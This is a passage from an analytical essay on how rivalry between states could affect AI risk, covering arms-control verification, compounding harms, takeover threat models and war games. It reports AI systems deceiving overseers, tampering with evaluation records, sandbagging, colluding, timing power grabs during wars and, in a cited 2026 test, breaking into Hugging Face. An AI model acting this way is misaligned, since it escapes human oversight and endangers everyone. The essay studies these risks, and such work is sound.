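A treaty can even survive the disappearance of one of its parties. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing START I, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In 1992 all four accepted the treaty's obligations, and all but Russia agreed to give up the weapons. However, Russia and the United States were on unusually good terms at the time.

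### The dead zone

Even a fast and flexible treaty needs a way to catch cheats. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that how well cheating can be detected depends on two features of a technology. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, since inspectors of a widely used technology will learn about much more than the treaty covers.

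| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: no agreements |

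Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but can't risk revealing the secrets that inspectors would learn. They examined 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, and placed five in the dead zone. States reached an agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking that its members comply.

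The superpowers found it easier to agree on missile limits once military rockets were easier to tell apart from civilian ones. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the Soviet military. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

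The United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on missiles, but repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. When the Carter administration sought a ban on these weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal enough information to create an unacceptable risk.

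Nuclear technology is as easy to disguise as space technology, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But an inspector who sees all of a country's civilian nuclear programme learns little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage. They also thought inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack.

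In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone. The software that plans deliveries for a shop can also plan them for an army, and an inspector could tell the two uses apart only by examining the code, the training data and how the owner uses the system. Such an inspection would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses, so they think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail. They prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

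The evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Their 2023 study deliberately left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and in 2025 they described AI as a technology of that kind, so they drew their rule from data that exclude AI. One of their five cases, the motor vehicle, is also weak support, because no government seems to have tried seriously to ban military trucks. The satellite case is stronger, because both sides wanted an agreement and the records show that verification problems repeatedly hindered it.

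Their argument about AI also assumes that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time. If one power had a large lead, agreement would be even harder, because that power would have less to gain from restraint and its rivals would have more to hide.

### Harms that compound

AI could also weaken governments from within. The philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides this danger into three claims:

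- **Harms.** AI causes several distinct kinds of damage, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and easier access to biological weapons.
- **Interaction.** Together these do much more damage than they would do separately.
- **Catastrophe.** The combined damage is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Bales's argument depends mostly on the second claim, that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain, where the health system had little spare capacity at the worst times. Rich and powerful people may be able to shield themselves, which gives them less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

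In an invented example, a government can handle 10 units of trouble a year and faces two emergencies of 7 units each. It could deal with either one alone, but if both happen in the same year, it will leave 4 units unaddressed.

Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, which limits how far his model applies to the turbulence scenario. The assumption is fairly loose, because he counts even the years of American primacy after the Cold War as a world with several powers. It would rule out a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, but not one that frightened its rivals yet could not ignore their united opposition. Bales drops the assumption only when he describes how a polycrisis might end, with extreme concentration of power as one possibility.

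He also assumes that change will be slow enough that people can keep up if AI helps them, so his model poorly fits the fastest versions of the intelligence explosion. He doesn't estimate how likely a polycrisis is, and he leaves out AI's benefits to explore how things could go badly wrong. His examples are mostly domestic, but they matter for diplomacy because a government struggling with unrest and repeated emergencies has less attention for a long negotiation and less political support for concessions to a rival.

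In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak guessed that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the cause will be a mixture of failures, including safety incidents, inequality, loss of trust and a lack of international cooperation. He compares this "hot mess" to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In one of his illustrations, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use AI in an attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to laboratories and national security work. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and feels tempted to strike. This rivalry resembles the one in the turbulence scenario, but it grows out of domestic trouble.

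Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well, and he does not estimate how likely each bad outcome is relative to the others. He also defines the hot mess as a catch-all, so almost any disaster with several causes would count as evidence for it.

### Crises that led to cooperation

Bales acknowledges that harms can sometimes offset one another, for example if a dramatic accident leads governments to regulate AI more carefully. Nuclear history provides examples. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline between their capitals, and in August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

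Governments acted even faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. They adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents that September, and it came into force in October. If AI capability doubled every seven months, it would not quite double in those six months.

Other crises had the opposite effect. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the quarrel wrecked a summit in Paris that might have helped the test ban talks. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II missile treaty, and the Senate never approved it.

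The agreements of 1963 were easier to reach because they required little of either side. The hotline revealed no secrets. The test ban talks had been stuck for years on inspections for underground tests, so the negotiators left those tests out and banned only the kinds that each country could detect from outside the other's territory. The proposed missile freeze would have required inspections, and it failed in 1964 even though the Cuban missile crisis was still recent. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the crisis made arms control more desirable but did not solve its verification problems.

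The crisis was also sudden, and it frightened both governments at once. Barak contrasts the world's quick reaction to Covid with its slow response to climate change, and worries that the dangers of AI may be more like climate change in being diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until they suddenly worsen. An AI accident that alarmed Washington and Beijing equally might have the same effect as the Cuban crisis. If each blamed the other, the accident could be more like the U-2 affair.

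It also helped that neither superpower expected the other to gain a permanent advantage during the months of negotiation that followed the Cuban crisis. A state that is behind in AI might fear that the leader would gain such an advantage, and suspect it of using the talks to gain time.

An essay in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, gives a reason to make agreements before a crisis. States on fairly good terms can create arrangements that reduce the danger if relations later worsen. Its example is the Vienna Document, under which European countries, Russia and the United States share information about their armed forces. The essay observed that the arrangement had lasted even though US-Russian relations had soured.

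The war in Ukraine tested this idea severely. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded later that month. Nuclear arms control then came apart over the next four years:

- **August 2022:** Russia barred American inspectors from sites covered by New START. Both countries had already paused inspections because of Covid.
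- **February 2023:** Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, but said that it would respect the limits on warheads and launchers.
- **November 2023:** Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States had signed but never ratified.
- **July 2024:** China suspended its arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.
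- **February 2026:** New START expired with no replacement in place, which left no treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals.

Rivalry was enough to stop the inspections, even though the missiles were easy to distinguish from civilian rockets and the two countries had decades of experience in counting them. Rapid technological change was not the main cause of the decline. An agreement on AI would face the same political difficulties and would be much harder to verify.

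Some narrow cooperation continued. A few days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian and US armed forces set up a new telephone line to avoid accidental clashes. In 2023, Russia said it would keep warning the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. These measures require little sacrifice and no inspections, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would probably require large sacrifices and be hard to verify without inspections.

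## How a misaligned AI could gain power while states are in conflict

A breakdown of cooperation leads to an AI takeover only if a misaligned AI can use it to gain power. Conflict between states might help such an AI in four ways. Governments under pressure may give AI more authority and check its work less. They may also each resist a rogue AI alone, and one may even ally with it.

Bales argues that a takeover is more plausible in a society already in crisis. If powerful people have put AI systems in charge of a great deal, those systems need less ability to seize the rest. The attempt is also less risky, so even a system with a weak desire for power might try. People coping with several emergencies take longer to notice the danger and agree on a response. Bales presents this as a supplement to the usual arguments for expecting a takeover, not as a separate argument.

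### Authority under pressure

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) examines why somebody might release a dangerous AI on purpose, whereas other discussions often assume that its developers will try to confine it. One reason is that a company that lets AI run its business may outcompete one that doesn't. The risk of an expensive malfunction won't deter everybody. Financial firms still trust algorithms with enormous sums, even though a software fault lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

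Armed forces face similar pressure. Sotala cited work from 2012 on the American military's plan to move people from "in the loop", where a person orders each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. Some missile defences already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. In a war, an army that insists on human approval may lose engagements to one that no longer requires it.

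Desperate people on the losing side of a war might also free an AI they knew to be dangerous, an idea Sotala credits to James Miller. Suppose a leader has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the war, and releasing the AI would raise this to 30 per cent but kill everyone in the other 70 per cent of cases. A leader who cared only about their own survival would release it. The rest of the world, which would have survived the leader's defeat, would bear most of the risk.

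Few leaders are that selfish, and even those few usually need other people's help. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry and transport, but many officials and commanders did not carry out the order. Releasing an AI might require far fewer people to cooperate.

An AI can also gain control without anyone releasing it. If its advice has been good for years, officials may stop checking it, and Sotala notes that following a recommendation helps people avoid blame. A wartime official who overruled the AI and then lost a battle would have to justify that decision. Sotala gives the example of robots that point out hidden snipers to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust a robot enough to shoot wherever it points, their decision to fire is a formality, and arming the robot only removes that step. However, a good record in peacetime is weak evidence of how a system will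 behave in a war unlike anything in its training.

Outside checks on AI systems may weaken too. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He expected them to fight wars as well, because decisions would be too fast for people and because combatants often complicate a conflict on purpose. The less people understand about a system's decisions, the more they have to train it on results. The system may then learn to make the results look good, for example by tampering with the records that people use to judge it.

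Christiano thinks this dependence can end well. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could overpower humanity, but people reach that point only once they have good reason to believe the systems won't try. War could create the same dependence before anyone has that assurance.

### Failure at a vulnerable moment

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains why a takeover might coincide with a crisis. It describes two kinds of failure. In the first, people use AI to pursue what they can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems perform well in training because doing so helps them gain influence, so attempts to select well-behaved systems may only select those that appear well behaved.

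At first, influence-seeking AI systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails conspicuously, perhaps by stealing money or resisting shutdown. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from controlling what comes after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

Christiano thought that an unrecoverable failure would probably occur during a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because such a shock could set off the failure and would be the first moment at which recovery was impossible. A few automated systems might behave badly in conditions unlike those of their training. This would worsen the disturbance and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions, and frightened people would make further mistakes.

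A war could bring forward the point at which society can no longer recover from a general failure of AI systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a failure would do 60 units of damage today, and that this figure grows by 10 a year as society hands more over to AI. Suppose also that society can recover from anything below 100 units in peacetime, but only from less than 70 in wartime. A general failure would then become unrecoverable after four years in peacetime, but after only one year if there is a war.

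The war therefore brings the danger forward by three years. If researchers learn to align AI in the third year, they can prevent the disaster in peacetime but not in war. If they need ten years, peace only postpones the disaster unless people use the time to reduce their dependence on AI.

This argument depends on how common influence-seeking systems are, and Christiano said he didn't know. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also counted war among the factors that could make things worse, but kept it separate from the failure he mainly wanted to explain, because he was trying to show how things could go wrong under business as usual.

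### Acting early at poor odds

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking AI systems wait until humanity can no longer recover. Sotala argues that some AIs would act sooner if they had competitors. Each would act when its overall chance of success was highest, and waiting would give the others time to move first.

Suppose that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of seizing power today and would have a 50 per cent chance after a year of preparation. If it had no competitors, it would wait. If there is an 85 per cent chance that another AI will seize power during the year and shut it out, waiting is worth only

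0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5 per cent

The AI does better by acting now. With these figures, it acts at once whenever the chance of being shut out is above 80 per cent.

Conflict between states could shorten an AI's time horizon, because a missile could destroy its data centre or its owners could replace it with a newer model to keep up with the enemy. A race between states also makes it more likely that several advanced AIs will exist, each built by people with a reason to hide it from their rivals.

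Sotala calls one version of this future "the wars of the desperate AIs". In it, many AIs that are not especially capable turn on humanity even though they know they will probably fail, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI might also aim for less than world domination, such as enough independence to defend itself against a stronger AI.

An early takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success will probably fail, and a failure that people survive can warn them to be more careful. During a war, though, each side might blame the damage on the other and miss the warning.

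Sotala's argument applies only to AIs that expect to gain more from a risky bid for power than from continued cooperation. It also assumes that they can't agree among themselves. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai suggested that AIs might combine their goals and become copies of one another, which people can't do. AIs with that option could wait and act together, which would give people fewer warnings and the AIs a better chance of success.

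### Defenders who fight separately

An AI doesn't have to be stronger than all of humanity to gain power if humanity is divided. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano wrote that failure would presumably come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity. He was reluctant to emphasize this because it makes unity and stability look like a solution when they are only a stopgap. Carl Shulman agreed that other powerful tools could have the same result, and added that a rogue AI could act earlier because humanity isn't united in practice.

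Imagine two hostile blocs that each hold half of the world's capacity to resist a rogue AI, and that each use 40 per cent of their share to guard against the other. The AI attacks one of them. How much resistance it meets depends on what the blocs do:

| What the blocs do | Capacity facing the AI |
|---|---|
| Make a truce and both fight the AI | 1.0 |
| Both fight the AI but keep guarding against each other | 0.6 |
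| Make a truce, but only the attacked bloc fights the AI | 0.5 |
| Make no truce, and only the attacked bloc fights the AI | 0.3 |

An AI with a strength of 0.4 would lose in the first three cases and win in the last. Resistance falls most when the second bloc doesn't help, which halves it even if there is a truce. It then falls from 0.5 to 0.3 because the attacked bloc has to keep guarding its border.

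The example leaves out most of what the second bloc might do. It might see the AI's attack as an opportunity and press its own war harder, which would leave the attacked bloc with less than 0.3 to spare. It might mistake the AI's operations for its enemy's. Or it might recognize the AI as a threat to itself and join its enemy in fighting it. States have often joined with enemies against a shared threat. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies within weeks of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, after two decades of hostility. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war in 1937 to fight Japan, but they were fighting each other again by January 1941.

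Beating one bloc would not give the AI control of the world, because the other would still have its 0.5 and would no longer need to hold any of it back to use against its old enemy. The AI would have to gain more than 0.1 from its first victory, after its losses, to be stronger than the remaining bloc. A takeover could be terrible without covering the whole world, as in a future Shulman imagined where American and Chinese AI systems take over their own countries, Japan's AI systems stay under human control, and both kinds of state survive.

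The blocs' defensive capacities can't simply be added together to measure how well they could resist a rogue AI. Missiles aimed at an enemy's cities are of little use against one, but networks secured against enemy hackers might also keep out the AI. Rivalry might also lead states to build more defences than they would have built in peacetime. If those defences run on the AI that goes rogue, some of each bloc's capacity should be counted as the AI's.

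### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used three historical cases to argue that a small force can conquer a much larger society without a huge advantage in technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and helped bring down an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men, although some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

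All three found local allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards later took control of their allies' lands as well, breaking treaties they had signed. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly begin as a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win the war, but its AI advisers would be in charge by the end.

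Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and critics soon pointed to the role of disease. He responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but dropped that limit after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

Albuquerque had no plague or civil war to help him win, only quarrels between local powers that he could exploit. If Kokotajlo's final view is right, his cases are stronger evidence for the danger of division than for the danger of chaos, and ordinary rivalry between states might be enough to give an AI a chance to gain power.

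Historians such as Matthew Restall and Ross Hassig give the local allies a much larger part in the fall of the Aztec empire. They argue that the Tlaxcalans and others were fighting their own war against the Aztecs and found the Spaniards useful. This fits Kokotajlo's point about division, but it weakens his suggestion that the conquistadors won through superior cunning. It also means that less of the conquest can be credited to the tiny Spanish force.

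Kokotajlo also understates the failures. He says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea to rival traders. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four of them survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. A list of successful conquests shows that such conquests are possible, but not how often attempts succeed.

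The comparison with AI has another weakness. The Tlaxcalans had never seen a European empire and had little reason to think their new allies would end up ruling them, whereas modern governments have read many warnings about AI. Those warnings would help only if a government fighting for its survival still acted on them and could tell that an AI offering help was misaligned.

### Rivalry and alliance in AI 2027

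Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario about a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor. OpenBrain finds inconclusive evidence that its best AI is misaligned and has been lying about safety research, while China is only months behind. The story has two endings, depending on whether the Americans slow down.

In the ending where they race on, they keep using the AI because they fear China, and both countries build huge arsenals of AI weapons. The two sides then negotiate what looks like a peace agreement, with their AIs as advisers. But the AIs have made a deal with each other, and once they no longer need people, the system they jointly created kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The AIs gain power from the threat of a war that the two countries never fully fight, and they also benefit from the peace because it leaves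 their factories intact.

In the other ending, the Americans build a safer AI, and China's superintelligence turns out to be misaligned. According to the AI 2027 summary, the United States offers the Chinese AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. The deal works to the United States' benefit because the American AI is more capable and has more computing power. If the Chinese AI had been stronger, the Americans could have done little to hold it to its promise.

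In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger also list collaboration with a large state as one way an AI could achieve global dominance. They expect the most dangerous period to run from the first AI that can improve itself until one or more AIs hold global power. During that period, an AI may be only slightly more capable than people and have to fight for its survival, so an ally with an army and power stations would be valuable.

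*AI 2027* presents itself as one of many possible futures, and a scenario is not evidence that its events are likely. Its main assumption about the American industry, that one company has a clear lead, soon looked doubtful because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. This scenario is closer to Sotala's world of competing AIs, where an AI has less time to wait for the perfect moment.

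### Bargaining between AI and humanity

An AI that wants more power might still prefer a deal to a fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory to this choice. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as people. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

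As in wars between states, the two sides could avoid fighting and share what it would have destroyed. If a side has a probability p of winning and the war would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, that side can expect p(1 − d) from fighting. If the odds are even and a war would destroy 20 per cent, each side can expect 0.4 of the total, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6.

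The surplus disappears if both sides are too optimistic. If the AIs put their chance of winning at 70 per cent and humanity puts its own at 60 per cent, the AIs expect 0.56 from a war and humanity expects 0.48. These add up to 1.04, which is more than the total available, so no division can give both sides what they expect from fighting.

Goldstein thinks people and AIs would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its test scores, and there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from. AIs may also reason from evidence differently than people do. Some human leaders might not take AIs seriously as opponents, and so feel certain of winning.

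He also expects commitment problems, because AIs that keep improving can't easily promise to respect today's bargain. The problem is worse because people and AIs would be bargaining over whether an AI may improve itself, which would make it stronger, and whether it accepts an off-switch, which would make it weaker. Any compromise on either issue changes the balance of power on which the compromise rests.

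A war that did begin might be hard to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war:

| Choices | Payoff to each side |
|---|---|
| Both choose limited war | 0.4 each |
| One chooses total war | 0.3 for it, 0 for the other |
| Both choose total war | 0.1 each |

Restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. Human enemies get that confidence from what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious dividing lines such as a river, a border, or the difference between nuclear and other weapons. These work best when both sides have something similar to lose, but AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities.

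Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they improve, and property rights that would let AIs gain from trade. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. He wants each AI to identify strongly with a human state, so that AIs find it harder to unite against humanity. Such loyalty could backfire in the turbulence scenario by tying the AIs more closely to the rivalry between those states.

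The model treats humanity as a single party, but states in conflict don't act as one. Suppose that the AIs' chance of defeating humanity is 10 per cent in peacetime and 40 per cent while the great powers are fighting each other. If the AIs' attack would destroy 20 per cent of everything, they could expect to gain 0.32 of the original total by attacking during the war, but only 0.08 by attacking after it. Governments might promise them 0.32 not to attack, but would have little reason to keep that promise once they had made peace with each other. The AIs would then be like Powell's declining state, with a reason to strike while the war lasted. If they expected to grow stronger anyway, they would have less reason to hurry, and humanity would have more reason to strike first.

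### Misbehaviour in current models

Christiano predicted in his talk that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear before any catastrophe. Some of that evidence has now appeared. In 2026, developers and government testers reported that advanced models had cheated on tasks, concealed shortcuts, deceived outsiders and quietly done worse work than they could. These findings support one premise of the takeover argument, that training can leave a model with unintended behaviour that its overseers don't always catch.

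Cheating to get a better score doesn't show that a model wants power, has aims that last beyond the task, or can work with other models against people. Similarly, choosing aggressive moves in a simulated crisis doesn't show that a model seeks anything for itself. Tests in ordinary conditions are also a poor guide to what models would do in a war.

Christiano's argument depends on how models respond to correction. A model that is penalized for misbehaving might learn to behave well, or it might learn which kinds of misbehaviour people notice. He thought it unclear which it would learn. Models that conceal their shortcuts are a small example of the second outcome. But a lack of open power-seeking can't settle the question, because a system waiting for a vulnerable moment would behave well until then.

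### When conflict would not help an AI

Conflict could also make it harder for a misaligned AI to gain power. Rival states watch each other's AI systems closely, and unlike a developer, a rival has nothing to lose by exposing a fault. An American intelligence service that found a Chinese model deceiving its owners would have good reason to publish the evidence, unless it preferred to exploit the weakness. But Chinese leaders might dismiss the warning as propaganda, especially if the model advised them to.

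Sabotage and bombing could slow AI progress, which would give researchers more time. In the earlier example, a war cut the time until a general AI failure became unrecoverable from four years to one. If the fighting also halved the growth in dependence on AI, to 5 units a year, the time would be two years. Restoring the full four years would require cutting growth by three-quarters, to 2.5 units a year. The destruction of many data centres might slow growth that much, but dependence would grow faster if the war led both sides to automate their armies.

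A misaligned AI would also need much of what a major war would destroy. It would run on specialized chips that few factories can make, and it would depend on power stations and the people who maintain them. Until robots can do that maintenance, an AI that provoked a nuclear war might destroy itself. It would gain more from a long confrontation that kept governments frightened and investing in AI, or from a small war far from its data centres.

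Finally, an AI may not need a conflict to gain power. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* includes a gradual route, in which people automate one task after another because machines are cheaper and better, until AI systems run large parts of society. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens, and whose attempts to respond depend on the same automated systems. If an AI could gain power this way, avoiding war would do little to reduce the risk of takeover.

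Conflict between states matters most when the AI is moderately strong. In the two-bloc example, an AI weaker than 0.3 loses even if the blocs are divided, and one stronger than 1 wins even if they unite. If an AI's strength doubled every seven months, it would take about a year to grow from 0.3 to 1, so a truce would help only if it came within that year.

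## What war games and simulations show

No government has yet had to decide whether to let a rival pull decisively ahead in AI, so researchers have studied that decision through war games and simulations. In a war game or tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies in a fictional crisis, and a facilitator tells them what happens after each round of decisions. Researchers have also run simulations in which AI models make the decisions for fictional countries.

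### Races and raids

Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and others developed Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build very powerful AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. The developers have published lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play.

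Players usually raced to develop AI. The companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The game's developers told Axios that this worry had grown over time. Players also competed for researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and they made the game world less stable.

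Because players chose to attack, the attacks are the best evidence from any game that the third link in the turbulence scenario is at least psychologically plausible. It is hard to conclude more, because the attacks are reported only as happening "sometimes", with no rate given, and players don't face the real consequences of bombing a laboratory.

One published account of an early role-playing game about AI shows how such an attack might unfold. After the United States made a move that turned the rest of the world against it, China combined cyberattacks with a conventional strike on Alphabet's headquarters in California. The strike achieved its aim, because Alphabet lost so many researchers that its last attempt to build AGI failed on a roll of the dice. But the American president retaliated with strategic nuclear weapons. The game's rules made the strike unusually effective by letting a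 single attack eliminate most of a company's talent.

Facilitators' opinions can also affect the results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an Intelligence Rising session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He may well have been right, but the players learned about that danger from his theory of Chinese behaviour, and another moderator might have ruled differently.

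RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attacks. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the questions behind it: when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect its willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND calls its findings so far initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. An earlier RAND game, presented in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), dealt more broadly with how AGI might change relations between states.

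Breakwater could help to settle whether expecting a first-mover advantage makes people more aggressive. In the exercise that Predd and colleagues ran, it may have done so, or hawkish participants may have been more inclined to expect such an advantage. Designers could test this by randomly giving similar groups different forecasts and keeping everything else the same.

### A cyberattack of unknown origin

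RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are about responding to a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions in which participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the other 33.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are occurring around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

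Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them more inclined towards aggressive options.

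This is a serious weakness in the defence against a misaligned AI. If the AI attacked when Washington already suspected Beijing, the United States might mobilize against China during the first week, even if the AI had deceived no one. China is the country whose help the United States would most need.

Nobody in these sessions discovered the rogue AI in time. The facilitators revealed it once it had spread, by which point many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. All four groups then wanted international cooperation, including with China, and ways to counterattack. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

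The exercise can't show whether China would have cooperated, because every participant was on the American side. The scenario was also fixed in advance, so even a perfect decision in the first turn could not have contained the agents. With only four runs, a response that just half of all such groups would choose still has a 6 per cent chance of appearing in all four.

A real incident has since made this premise more plausible. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts that in 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities. They did this to complete the test, which is very different from seeking power. But a victim who saw only the intrusion would have had little reason to suspect that AI models had carried it out without human orders.

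In July 2026 CSIS also ran an exercise on AI-enabled cyberattacks with members of two US House committees. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. The exercise was useful practice, but the lawmakers already knew who the attacker was, so they did not have to identify it, the problem that most troubled participants in the RAND sessions.

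*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a different RAND scenario, about domestic turbulence, played in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about job losses and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to separate protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to respond. They thought the Chinese messages succeeded, despite being unconvincing, because many people already distrusted the government and AI companies. They also found that the United States and its allies lacked good ways to identify an attacker and respond together. The Chinese attack was scripted, so the games show how people might cope with one but not whether China would launch it.

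RAND has repeated the format many times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that follows the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on another 26 games. More sessions give designers more chances to learn what officials would ask for and what they would overlook. But more sessions would not show how likely the crisis is, because the designers choose it.

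### Someone to play the AI

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop games, AI systems can be characters with goals of their own. About 25 such games helped shape the *AI 2027* scenario, so the scenario and the games are not independent evidence for each other.

When a person plays the AI, it can bargain, hide and wait in response to what participants decide, which the silent agents in Robot Insurgency could not do. But this also makes suspicion too easy, because everyone at the table knows that the AI might be plotting. A real government would have to infer this from ambiguous tests while its rival was catching up. The player also has to invent the AI's behaviour, and one participant complained that a player can list only a few of the many goals an AI might have.

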